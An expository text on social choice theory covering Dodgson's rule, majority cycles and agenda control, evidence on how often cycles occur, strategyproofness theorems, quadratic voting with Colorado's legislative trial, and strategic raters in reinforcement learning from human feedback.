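Dodgson's rule elects the alternative that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives on people's ballots to become the Condorcet winner. In the 100-person example, B needs none, C needs 16 (one on each of 16 ballots that rank it just below B), and A needs 22. With many alternatives, X may have to move up past several that it already beats before it can pass a rival that it still needs to beat. The program then has to find the combination of ballot changes that uses the fewest swaps, and the number of combinations grows very quickly.

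These results describe the worst case as the number of alternatives grows. A committee with five alternatives has only 120 rankings to check, however many people vote. Twenty alternatives are still manageable, because the best order for any set of alternatives at the top doesn't depend on how the rest are ordered. A program can find the best order for small sets and build up to larger ones, so it considers about a million sets instead of two quintillion rankings. For longer lists, exact solvers rule out large families of rankings at once, and they often succeed when there are few cycles.

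An approximation may be enough if the group wants a ranking that fits reasonably well. One simple method is to adopt the individual ranking that disagrees least with everyone else's. It has at most twice as many disagreements as the best possible ranking. If two people order a pair of options differently, one of them must also disagree with the best ranking on that pair, so the two people's disagreements with each other can't exceed their combined disagreements with the best ranking. Adding this up over all pairs of people shows that individual rankings have, on average, at most twice the minimum number of disagreements. The adopted ranking has no more than the average, so it is within the same limit.

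But a ranking can meet this standard and still have the wrong winner. In the 100-person example, the best ranking has 115 disagreements. The ranking A, B, C has 155, well within the factor of two, although it puts A first and A loses to both other alternatives. An approximation is in effect a different voting rule, and a group should check its properties separately. There is also a question of trust. Anyone can count the disagreements in a published ranking, but it may be very hard to confirm that no other ranking has fewer. (Some theorists have hoped that hard computations would also deter strategic voters.)

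### When nobody can list the options

An assistant can give far more replies than anyone could list, let alone rank. A developer who wants people to vote on them therefore has to use a shortlist, ask about replies one at a time, or ask about features of replies.

If a language model generates the shortlist, many of the replies may differ only in wording. Plurality and the Borda count are then poor choices, because the result depends on how many versions of each reply are on the list. Ranked pairs and Split Cycle are better, but they are guaranteed to avoid this problem only for exact clones, meaning replies that everyone ranks next to each other. Otherwise, adding a similar reply may still change the result. The same problem arises in training from human feedback.

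Asking people to approve or grade replies one at a time avoids ranking. Different people can grade different replies, and adding a reply need not change the grades of the others. However, a reply may get a high average just because its graders happened to be generous.

Voting on features seems the most efficient method, since 20 yes-or-no questions can describe over a million kinds of reply, but the winning answers may combine into a reply that nobody voted for. Suppose 13 people vote on whether replies should give a verdict, cite sources and include a warning. Three people want only a verdict, three want only sources and three want only a warning. Another three each want a different pair of these features, and one person wants all of them. Each feature then loses by 7 votes to 6, so the assistant gives replies with none of the three, even though everyone wanted at least one.

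## Majority cycles, control of the agenda and the idea of a collective will

A group can avoid ranking a long list of options by voting on two at a time. But when majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes determines the winner.

### Picking the winner by ordering the votes

The 99 people divide equally among the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A chair can make any of the three responses win by putting the other two to a vote first, which eliminates the only one that could beat it. To get B, for example, the chair starts with A against C.

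In *Complexities of Majority Voting*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2015) notes that English-speaking legislatures generally vote on pairs like this, while parliaments in continental Europe more often consider options one by one until a majority accepts one. The chair still has power under the one-by-one method. Suppose people accept an option only if it is their favourite among those left. A chair who wants B can put up A first. A fails with 33 votes, and B then beats C.

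The chair can even get a response chosen that everyone ranks below another. Suppose everyone ranks D, in which the assistant scolds the user for asking, just below C. The chair puts B against C, the winner against A, and that winner against D. B beats C, and A beats B. D then beats A, because the two groups that rank C above A also rank D above A. The assistant therefore scolds its users, although all 99 people would rather it simply declined.

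Voters can prevent this result by looking ahead. If they know that A would lose to D in the last round, they will treat a vote for A in the second round as a vote for D. B then survives the second round and wins. But the order still matters. With only A, B and C, starting with A against B now leads to B instead of C, and the other two orders lead to A and C, so the chair can still get any of the three by choosing the order.

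### Policies with more than one dimension

Many decisions are about quantities and so have no short list of options. Suppose that Eve, Finn and Gita are choosing two numbers for the assistant: the percentage of moral questions on which it gives its own verdict, and the percentage of replies that carry a warning. Eve's ideal is (40, 40), Finn's is (60, 40) and Gita's is (40, 60). Each prefers whichever policy is closer to their ideal in straight-line distance. The group starts at (45, 45), and somebody proposes four changes in turn.

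| Policy | Eve's distance | Finn's distance | Gita's distance | Who votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (45, 45) | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.8 | |
| (54, 54) | 19.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 | Finn and Gita |
| (54, 27) | 19.1 | 14.3 | 35.8 | Eve and Finn |
| (72, 45) | 32.4 | 13.0 | 35.3 | Finn and Gita |
| (9, 45) | 31.4 | 51.2 | 34.4 | Eve and Gita |

Every change wins by two votes to one, yet all three people end up much further from their ideals than they began. Each time, the proposer uses the fact that two people are equally happy with a policy and with its mirror image across the line joining their ideals. A policy slightly closer to both ideals than the mirror image therefore gets both their votes, however bad it is for the third person.

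In 1967 the economist Charles Plott showed that a policy no proposal can beat exists only under demanding conditions. Suppose an odd number of people each prefer policies closer to their own ideal, and no two people share an ideal. The unbeatable policy must then be one person's ideal, and the others must form pairs whose ideals lie on a straight line through it, on opposite sides. For example, suppose five people have ideals at (50, 50), (40, 50), (70, 50), (50, 30) and (50, 60). Any move from (50, 50) helps at most one person in each pair and makes the person at (50, 50) worse off, so at most two people support it. But if the person at (70, 50) changes their ideal to (70, 60), the proposal (49, 53) beats (50, 50) by three votes to two.

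Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that if people prefer policies closer to their own ideal and every policy can be beaten by some other, a chain of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. The proposer uses mirror images to lead the group so far out that a majority would prefer the target to the current policy, and then proposes the target. Norman Schofield extended this in 1978 to a much wider class of smooth preferences. He also gave conditions under which the group can follow a continuous path, along which each policy beats the ones before it. Jeffrey Banks later found mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs and corrected them.

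### What keeps majorities from wandering

These theorems show where a proposer *could* lead a group that votes on each proposal without looking ahead. Rival proposers would make this harder. An alternative x *covers* y if x beats y and everything that y beats. Miller explains that x covers y whenever everyone prefers x to y. C therefore covers D, and (45, 45) covers (9, 45). Somebody competing for majority support has no reason to propose a covered alternative, because the one that covers it would do at least as well against every rival.

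The alternatives that nothing covers form the *uncovered set*. McKelvey proved in 1986 that, when people judge by distance, this set lies near the middle of their ideals. The limit depends on the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half the ideals on either side. No uncovered policy is further from this circle's centre than four times its radius. For Eve, Finn and Gita, the centre is about (46, 46) and the limit is about 23 units, which excludes the last two policies in the table. This is reassuring if people look ahead or can make counterproposals, but a single proposer facing people who do neither can still get D.

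Rules can also keep proposals off the agenda. Kenneth Shepsle argued in 1979 that this is why legislatures are more stable than the theorems suggest. If the three people vote on one number at a time, their preferences on each are single-peaked and the median is 40 both times, so they choose (40, 40). No change to a single number can then win. Finn and Gita both prefer (50, 50), but they can't propose it because it changes both numbers at once.

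The result also depends on how the question is divided. If the group votes on the total of the two numbers and then on the difference between them, the medians are 100 and 0, which gives (50, 50). The political scientist William Riker pointed out in 1980 that people who dislike a rule's results will try to change the rule, so the instability may simply move to the choice of institutions.

Proposals also take time and effort. No change from (45, 45) can bring two people more than 1.7 units closer to their ideals each. If people support a change only when it brings them at least 2 units closer, the group will stay where it is. (Deliberation may help as well, by making preferences more single-peaked.)

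### How likely cycles are in theory

The best-known estimate comes from a model called *impartial culture*, in which each voter is equally likely to have any possible ranking. Three voters ranking three options can produce 216 profiles. Twelve of these are cycles, six in each direction, so the probability is 5.6%. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

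To derive this, we treat the margins of A over B, B over C and C over A as normally distributed, with a correlation of −1/3 between any two. A cycle occurs when all three margins have the same sign. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. In simulations with 25 voters and ten options, nearly half the elections had no Condorcet winner.

The model is misleading because it makes the two options in every pair equally popular on average, so chance decides every majority even in a huge electorate. Suppose instead that each voter has a 52% chance of preferring A to B and a 52% chance of preferring A to C. With 100,000 voters, the standard deviation of A's share is only about 0.16 percentage points, so A will almost certainly beat both. A large electorate reproduces the pattern of majority preferences in the population. That pattern could be a cycle, so only data can show how common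 cycles are.

### How often cycles occur in practice

Van Deemen's 2014 review of the evidence covered 265 elections, 25 of which had a cycle. That is 9.4%, close to the theoretical figure. But the elections ranged from small bodies to large electorates, and researchers are more likely to report a cycle than the lack of one. Van Deemen concluded that the question was unsettled.

Regenwetter and colleagues argued for using preferences from surveys instead of theoretical distributions. They were also concerned that the majority in a sample may not match the majority in the population. Popov, Popova and Regenwetter later resampled the ballots from 12 presidential elections of the American Psychological Association repeatedly and found cycles in fewer than 0.3% of the samples, according to Song (2021), in *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle*.

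Ranked ballots from public elections point the same way. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 American elections in which nobody won a majority of first choices. Only such elections can lack a Condorcet winner. An earlier analysis of 147 of them had found just one that did. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, examined a larger collection:

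| Source of ballots | Number | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public offices | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian mayors and state legislatures | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26%) |

Both American cycles were very close. In a Minneapolis council election in 2021, with about 10,000 voters, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight people had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead of below, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In an Oakland school board election in 2022, the smallest of the three margins was 46 votes.

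The online polls are very different. Those with a Condorcet winner had on average nine options and only 33 ballots, and some of those without one had ties rather than cycles. In an earlier set of polls, Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found cycles in 17% of those with at least ten votes, but in only 2.1% of those with at least 100. Small groups choosing among many options can therefore expect cycles fairly often, and the same may be true of a few raters comparing AI outputs.

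How often majority cycles occur also depends on what is being ranked. In the mixed collection studied in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an alternative that tied with some others but lost to none. The remaining 6% must contain a cycle. For rankings of cities, the corresponding share is 35%.

In the widest survey of national elections, *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) converted people's ratings of parties or candidates into rankings for 253 elections in 59 countries. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for underrepresented groups of voters. They attribute the lack of cycles to ideology, since people rarely rank a centrist party below the parties on both sides of it.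 But cycles do occur in large electorates. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found one in a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister.

Song checked every set of three politicians in 1,022 German surveys and found cycles in 206 of the 181,579 sets, or 0.11%. The chance that a long list contains a cycle somewhere may be much higher, because a survey with 21 politicians contains 1,330 overlapping sets of three. The 206 cycles could be spread over as many as a fifth of the surveys.

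### What missing rankings do to the counts

Many voters rank only one or two candidates, and Minneapolis allows at most three, so researchers have to decide how to treat unranked candidates. Graham-Squire and McCune treat them as tied for last place. A ballot that lists only A therefore counts for A against B, but counts for neither candidate when B is compared with C.

Incomplete rankings can hide a cycle or create one. If the 99 people list only their favourites, every pair ties 33 to 33, which hides the cycle. To see how one can be created, suppose 35 people rank A, B, C, another 33 rank B, C, A, and the other 32 would rank C, B, A but write down only C. B is the true Condorcet winner, but on the ballots A beats B by 35 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35.

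Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 shows how much can depend on the rankings voters leave blank. Instant runoff elected Mary Peltola, a Democrat, over the Republicans Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. On the ballots Graham-Squire and McCune tabulate, Begich beats Peltola by 87,888 to 79,458, but 21,237 people ranked only Palin. Peltola beats Palin by 91,277 to 86,044, but 11,262 people ranked only Begich. Both results would reverse if at least 70% of the Palin-only voters preferred Peltola to Begich and at least 74% of the Begich-only voters preferred Palin to Peltola. Because Begich clearly beats Palin, the result would then be a cycle. This seems unlikely, because it requires most Palin-only voters to prefer the Democrat to the other Republican.

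Barbaro and Kurella tested whether their treatment of unrated parties affected how often cycles appeared. They first ranked these parties last, then gave them the median rating from other respondents. The change may alter some Condorcet winners, but cycles stayed about as rare. Missing ratings are therefore less likely to explain why cycles were rare, at least in surveys where most people rate most parties.

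### Whether the people have a will

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that it is meaningless to describe the result of a vote as the will of the people. If there is a cycle, the result depends on who controlled the agenda. Even without one, reasonable rules can choose different winners from the same ballots, and nothing makes one of them the people's real choice. Since we often can't tell whether somebody manipulated a vote, Riker thought we should not infer a popular will from any result. He valued elections because they let voters remove officials.

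Riker's first argument depends on both the philosophical question of what a popular will would be and the partly separate question of how often cycles occur. Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare and that Riker had misread his historical examples. One example was the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico. Congressmen's votes didn't reveal their full rankings, so Riker had to reconstruct them, with far more missing than in the earlier cases of incomplete rankings. Mackie argued that better reconstructions removed the cycle.

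The newer data support Mackie on large elections but are much less informative about legislatures, where a few hundred people choose among versions of a bill and somebody can always draft another. Barbaro and Kurella found that two or three underlying dimensions were enough to describe people's ratings in 83% of elections, yet there were almost no cycles. One likely reason is that people were comparing a handful of parties, and nobody could add a new one positioned to beat the current leader. Riker's argument from cycles therefore remains serious wherever one person controls which proposals come up.

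His argument about rules doesn't depend on cycles. Vicente Fox won the most votes in the Mexican presidential election of 2000, although the survey data suggest that he would have lost to each rival in a two-way contest. But such conflicts are unusual. In the same surveys, 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners. When most reasonable rules agree, we can sensibly say that the group prefers the winner to the other options on the list. This is a weaker claim than saying that the group has a popular will in any strong sense. The Dutch party D66, for example, was the Condorcet winner in 2010 with about 7% of the vote, probably because many people found it acceptable but few preferred it to every other party.

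Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn offered a different reply in 1986. They argued that votes can express judgments about what would be right for the group, and that voting can be reliable evidence of what is right, even if it is sometimes wrong. On this view, a cycle means that at least one of the majorities is mistaken. This answers the charge that voting is meaningless if there is a correct answer and voters are good at finding it. The rarity of cycles is weak evidence for either assumption, because a shared ideology would also prevent cycles, even if it were wrong.

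John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn, in *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), accept that goals will conflict and base legitimacy on the reasons for a choice. In their formal account, a decision-maker considers a sequence of options. Each option must beat all the earlier ones, and every option left out must lose to something in the sequence. If majority preference is the standard, the chair of the 99 can justify A by saying that A beats B, and that B beats C and D. Similar sequences justify B and C. No sequence justifies D, because D beats only A, and C beats both A and D.

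This standard would be useful even if cycles were common, and it rules out the worst result of agenda control. But the chair can still choose whichever of A, B and C he likes and find an acceptable justification afterwards. The group can prevent this by fixing the order of votes, or drawing it by lot, before anyone knows the rankings.

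## Getting honest reports of preferences and of their strength

Fixing the order of votes limits what a chair can do, but voters can also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. Under plurality, the 100 people elect A with 40 votes, against 35 for C and 25 for B. The 25 supporters of B rank A last. If they vote for C instead of B, C beats A by 60 to 40 and they get their second choice rather than their third.

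The 35 supporters of C also rank A last, and they could make B win in the same way. But if both groups try this, B gets 35 votes, C gets 25, and A wins again, so strategic voters have to guess what everyone else will do.

Rules that use whole rankings have the same weakness. In the earlier example, 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A, and B wins the Borda count by 140 points to 120. If 21 of the 60 move B to the bottom of their ballots, B drops to 119 points and their favourite, A, wins.

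### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Majority rule between two alternatives is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the alternative the voter likes less. But suppose a rule picks exactly one winner for every combination of voters' rankings, and at least three alternatives can win. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if such a rule is strategyproof, it has a dictator, whose favourite among those alternatives always wins.

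A voting rule fails the test of strategyproofness if a voter can get a result they prefer by lying under even one combination of voters' preferences, though one vote in 100 rarely changes the result. Plurality fails this test. Suppose that when everyone votes honestly, A and C get 40 votes each, B gets 20, and ties go to A. A supporter of B who prefers C to A can then make C win by voting for C.

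The proof uses Arrow's theorem. We saw that a rule for choosing winners has a dictator if it meets two conditions. First, it never elects an alternative when everyone prefers some other one. Second, it satisfies a version of independence: if x wins in one profile and y in another, somebody ranks x against y differently in the two profiles. So we only need to show that a strategyproof rule meets both conditions. We assume that nobody ranks two alternatives equally, and ignore alternatives that can never win.

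Suppose x wins, one person changes their ballot, and z wins instead. The old ballot must rank x above z, because otherwise someone who honestly held that ranking would gain by submitting the new one. The new ballot must rank z above x for the same reason. So z must have overtaken x on that person's ballot, and x keeps winning if nothing overtakes it on any ballot.

Suppose x wins in one profile and y in another, although everyone ranks x against y the same way in both. On every ballot in both profiles, we move x and y to the top, keeping their order relative to each other. Nothing overtakes x in the first profile or y in the second, so each still wins. The profiles now differ only in how people rank the alternatives below x and y, so we can turn the first into the second without anything overtaking x. Then x must win in the second profile too. But y wins there, which is a contradiction, so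 the rule satisfies independence.

Finally, suppose y wins although everyone prefers x to y. If we move x to first place and y to second on every ballot, nothing overtakes y, so y still wins. But x wins in some profile, and nothing overtakes x when we change that profile into this one, because x is now first on every ballot. So x must also win, another contradiction.

Replacing rankings with scores or grades doesn't help. Gibbard's theorem covers any procedure in which people's actions, such as filling in a scorecard, determine the outcome without chance. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, somebody's best action sometimes depends on what others do. Under approval voting, for example, a person who prefers B to C and C to A should approve only B if the close contest is between B and C, but both B and C if it is between A and C. Both ballots are honest, but she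 has to guess how other people will vote to choose between them.

### Remedies and their costs

The theorem assumes that people may have any ranking. If preferences are single-peaked, a group can ask for everyone's favourite point and take the median. Eve, Finn and Gita wanted 40%, 40% and 60% of replies to carry a warning. With the average, honest answers would give about 47%, and Gita could get exactly 60% by claiming to want 100%. With the median, the result is 40% whatever she claims. In general, someone whose ideal is above the median can change it only by naming a number below it, which moves the result further from what they want.

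Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that if a rule treats people alike, uses only their favourite points and is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences, it takes the median of those points and some fixed "phantom" votes. The designer can still influence the result by choosing the phantom votes. With three people and a scale from 0 to 100, two phantom votes at 0 make the lowest favourite point win, and two at 100 make the highest win.

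Taking medians also encourages honest reports on several numbers at once, provided that what a person wants on one doesn't depend on the others. If Gita wants warnings mainly because the assistant gives so many verdicts, she has to guess how the vote on verdicts will turn out before she can decide what to report about warnings.

Another remedy is *random dictatorship*, in which the group draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then it decides the outcome, so nobody has a reason to lie. Among the 100 people, A wins with probability 40%, C with 35% and B with 25%. B, the Condorcet winner, is therefore the least likely to win, and a compromise that everyone ranked second would have no chance.

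Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof rule combining rankings with chance is a lottery over rules in which either only one person's ballot matters or only two alternatives can win. For example, the 100 people could draw two of the three responses at random and hold a majority vote between them. B would then win with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, which seems much better than random dictatorship. But even if everyone agreed that A was best, the draw would leave A out a third of the time. With three or more alternatives, random dictatorship is the only one of these lotteries that never elects an alternative everyone ranks below the same other alternative.

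Strategic voting might be deterred if working out how to do it is computationally hard. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick showed in 1989 that under a variant of Copeland's rule, finding a ballot that makes a chosen alternative win is NP-hard. But this is only a worst-case result, and a voter with three alternatives has just six strict rankings to try.

Results about average cases further weaken the hope that the difficulty of computing a useful lie will keep voters honest. Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved in 2012 that if everyone's ranking is random and the voting rule isn't close to one of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem's exceptions, a random change to one random voter's ballot benefits that voter with a probability that falls only polynomially as voters and alternatives increase. Useful lies are then common enough to find without an enormous search. Real rankings aren't random, so this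 result doesn't show how often real voters could gain by lying, but a group still shouldn't rely on the computational difficulty.

Another way to encourage honest reports is to use money. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, people report what each alternative is worth to them in money, and the group chooses the one with the highest total. Each person then pays whatever their participation costs the others. Suppose A is worth $30 more than B to Eve, while B is worth $20 more than A to Finn and $5 more to Gita. A wins by $30 to $25. Without Eve, B would have won, so she pays the $25 that the others lose and is still $5 better off. Claiming that A was worth $100 more than B wouldn't change her payment. If Finn claimed $40, B would win, but he would pay $25 (Eve's loss of $30 minus Gita's gain of $5) for something worth $20 to him.

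To see why this works in general, let v_i(x) be the value of alternative x to person *i*. After the payment, *i* is left with

v_i(x) + the others' reported values for x − an amount that *i*'s report doesn't affect.

The group chooses x to maximize the total of reported values. If *i* is honest, this total equals the first two terms, so the group's choice is also the best one for *i*. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule out this mechanism because the mechanism assumes that each person values every outcome in money and that an extra dollar is worth the same to them whatever the outcome.

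This method has serious drawbacks. The payments have to leave the group, because if Finn and Gita shared Eve's $25, they could profit by exaggerating to raise it. The method also favours people who can afford to pay. And people can easily cheat together. If Finn and Gita each claim that B is worth $100 more, B wins and neither pays anything, because B would still have won if either one had been left out.

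### Why free scores invite exaggeration

An election without payments can ask people to score alternatives, but people can then exaggerate without penalty. In the earlier example, 40 people would each gain 10 units of welfare from having A instead of B, while the other 60 would each lose 1. If their honest scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, match these amounts, A gets 400 points and B gets 60. But if the 60 all give B a 10, B gets 600 and wins. Once everyone exaggerates, score voting between two alternatives becomes majority rule, and the scores no longer reflect how strong people's preferences are.

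*Quadratic voting* puts a price on strong claims. People buy as many votes as they like, and v votes cost v². Suppose that getting her way is worth u to a voter and that she thinks each vote raises the chance of it by p. She expects to gain puv from v votes, minus their cost of v². An extra vote is worth pu to her, while its cost at the margin is 2v, so she keeps buying until

v = pu/2.

If everyone has the same p, people buy votes in proportion to how much the result matters to them, and the alternative with the larger total value wins. With p = 0.2, each of the 40 buys 1 vote and each of the 60 buys a tenth of a vote, so A wins 40 to 6.

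People buy votes in proportion to how much they value the outcome only if the marginal cost of a vote rises in proportion to the number bought, as it does when v votes cost v². If every vote cost the same amount, people whose expected gain from a vote exceeded the price would buy as many as they could afford, and everyone else would buy none. If v votes cost v³, somebody with four times as much at stake would buy only twice as many votes.

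The derivation assumes that everyone has the same belief about their chance of deciding the result. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, studied what happens when people work this chance out for themselves. In their model, N people choose between two alternatives and pay in dollars. Each person's value is drawn independently from the same distribution, within fixed limits. People know their own value and the distribution, but not each other's values. When the vote is very close, the result shifts gradually from one alternative to the other.

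All voters except the most extreme have nearly, but not exactly, the same beliefs about p. Lalley and Weyl proved that the expected loss, compared with always choosing the alternative with the greater total value, shrinks to zero as N grows. The extreme voters matter when the average person favours one alternative. Typical voters then buy so few votes that the total stays near a constant, however large the group. If the result is partial only when the vote is very close, a voter with an extreme value on the losing side may find it worthwhile to buy enough votes to reverse the outcome alone. But the chance that such a voter exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/N.

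This strong result applies to a single choice between two options, made by people who calculate well. Value here means willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as welfare. Lalley and Weyl note that their result has no direct implications for an earlier model in which people vote on several issues without money. Most practical versions are closer to that earlier model.

### The trial in Colorado

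In 2019, more than 100 bills in the Colorado legislature, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for about $40 million. The year before, each House Democrat had voted for 15 bills, and too many bills had received roughly the same number of votes. So Chris Hansen, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, arranged an anonymous quadratic vote among his party's members.

Democratic lawmakers in Colorado voted on bills by spending credits instead of money. In their 2019 poll, The Colorado Sun reported, a bill on the gender pay gap came first and health care measures took five of the top ten places. Hansen thought the poll showed for the first time how strongly his colleagues felt. *Quadratic voting or how General Assembly Democrats decide what to fund* (Colorado Politics, 2021) describes a later round in which every Democratic lawmaker had 100 credits, enough for ten votes on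 one bill or five votes on each of four.

It is hard to tell whether the method improved the decisions. Hansen said many of the bills would have received money under any procedure. Senate Democrats ranked their favourite bills instead, and their appropriations chair thought this was simpler and gave a similar outcome. The poll was only advisory. *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature*, a report by RadicalxChange, the nonprofit that helped run the poll, says the method gave leaders clear priorities but acknowledges that they sometimes funded low-ranked bills they considered critical.

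Two of the session's most important proposals, on sports betting and taxpayer refunds, also got fewer votes. Hansen thought members saved their credits because they knew these would go ahead anyway. If he was right, members voted as the theory predicts when p differs between issues, and a bill's total did not measure how much they cared about it.

Secrecy was meant to help members vote honestly. According to KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado's statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022), Hansen argued that voting alone at home better showed members' actual preferences. But the secrecy also hid representatives' votes from the people they represent. In January 2024 a Denver judge ruled that the anonymous polls broke the state's open meetings law, The Colorado Sun reported. He allowed the parties to keep using quadratic voting if they made the votes public.

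### Wealth, collusion and fake identities

The most obvious objection to quadratic voting, that rich people can buy more votes, is a good one against the version that uses money. Organizers can instead give everyone an equal budget of credits, as in Colorado. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) mentions both versions, along with one in which shareholders get credits in proportion to their stock.

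Giving everyone an equal budget of credits keeps richer people from buying more votes, but it loses some information about how strong preferences are. If a person's votes are equally likely to make a difference on either of two issues, someone who values the issues at 4 and 3 units will spend 100 credits on 8 votes for the first and 6 for the second (8² + 6² = 100). Someone who values them at 40 and 30 units will do the same. The votes therefore show how much each issue matters to a person relative to the other issues on the ballot, but not whether one person has more at stake than another. Whether anyone can make that comparison is a separate question. Whoever chooses the issues also affects how many credits are left for each.

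Collusion is harder to prevent. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls it quadratic voting's most concerning disadvantage, with or without budgets. Each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last, so people gain by agreeing to spread their votes across each other's issues. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) works out the simplest case, in which two people each care about a different project. With 100 credits, each can buy 10 votes for their own project. If each instead spends 50 credits on each project, both projects get about 14.1 votes, an increase by a factor of √2.

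In quadratic voting, one person can gain extra votes without a partner by splitting credits among fake accounts. Someone who divides 100 credits equally among four accounts can buy five votes with each, or 20 in total. With 100 accounts, they can buy 100 votes. Organizers can stop this by checking identities, which is easy in a legislature but difficult on an open website or a blockchain.

Defenders of quadratic voting can reply that other voting methods are also open to collusion. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) suggests that collusion is unavoidable in voting and compares it to forming a political party. This is partly right, but in a majority vote between two alternatives, people who agree gain nothing by coordinating, because each already casts a full vote for what they want. Under quadratic voting, they can gain by dividing the vote purchases more evenly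 among themselves. A secret ballot helps prevent this because nobody can check whether a partner kept the bargain. The Colorado ruling therefore removed a protection against collusion as well as against political pressure.

### Raters who try to steer a language model

People who compare outputs for reinforcement learning from human feedback may care how the trained model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) treats them as strategic voters. In its model, each of k raters values a reply as a weighted sum of its features. Each rater compares n pairs of replies and makes fewer errors when the difference in value is larger. A dishonest rater answers as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model that gives the raters the highest average value.

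Raters can exaggerate even though each comparison has only two possible answers, because the developer infers how strong a preference is from how consistently the rater chooses. On the standard statistical assumption, a rater who picks the more cautious of two replies 95% of the time appears to have a preference about seven times as strong as that of a rater who picks it 60% of the time.

Raters can also gain by pretending to dislike a feature. In an everyday version of one of the paper's examples, Hana values only detail and Ivo values only caution. Reply X scores 1/2 on both features, while reply Y scores 3/4 on detail and 0 on caution. If both raters are honest, X has a total value of 1 and Y has 3/4, so the developer trains the model to give X. If Hana instead pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes detail, X appears to be worth nothing to her. Its total falls to 1/2, so the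 developer trains the model to give Y. Hana then gets 3/4 instead of 1/2, and Ivo gets nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that raters can manipulate two existing methods designed for people with diverse preferences. For one of them, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad. But strategyproof methods, under which no rater can gain by lying, can also perform badly. Without further assumptions, any such method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case, which is 1% with 100 raters. The proof turns the training method into a voting rule and applies a theorem of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite type, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed replies. The fixed rater's favourite reply may be worthless to everyone else, and the two fixed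 replies may be worthless to everybody.

The paper therefore proposes an approximately strategyproof rule called the *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. For each rater, the developer finds the weights that make that rater's answers most probable, known as the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), and then takes the median weight for each feature across raters. Since the estimates are uncertain, the developer considers every set of medians that fits the data reasonably well and chooses the model whose worst result across those sets is best. Overstating a weight has little effect on the median, just as Gita couldn't raise the number of warnings by claiming to want 100%.

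With d features, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve the temptation. The comparisons also have to cover the whole range of behaviour that a lie might produce, not only the best behaviour. If raters are honest, the shortfall in average value is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out constants and logarithms. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

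These guarantees depend on two demanding assumptions. The developer must be able to set the features independently, which isn't possible if, say, more detailed replies are always less cautious. The median weight must also be close to the average. If a few raters care intensely about something that most people barely notice, the median won't reflect their concern.

A later paper, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), avoids estimating strength by having people vote on each two-way choice that the deployed model will face and counting only which side each person favours. This is strategyproof, because people who exaggerate how much they care still have just one vote. Random dictatorship, in which a randomly drawn person decides each question, is a special case. A developer can give each person the same expected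 welfare without drawing anyone, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, by using a single model that answers partly at random.

The drawback is again that strong minority preferences count for too little. If a reply would benefit 99 people by 1 unit each and harm one person by 1,000 units, a randomly chosen person would still pick it 99 times in 100. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the loss from random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large. They found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model replies, because preferences in those data didn't have this extreme pattern.

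They also showed that ordinary training on pooled comparisons becomes strategyproof under three conditions: the training questions match those the model faces in use, raters answer without random error, and the model randomizes its answers to match how the raters are divided. If a developer has the model always give the highest-scoring reply, raters can again have an incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard training implicitly uses the Borda count, which people can manipulate by ranking a rival lower than they truly would.

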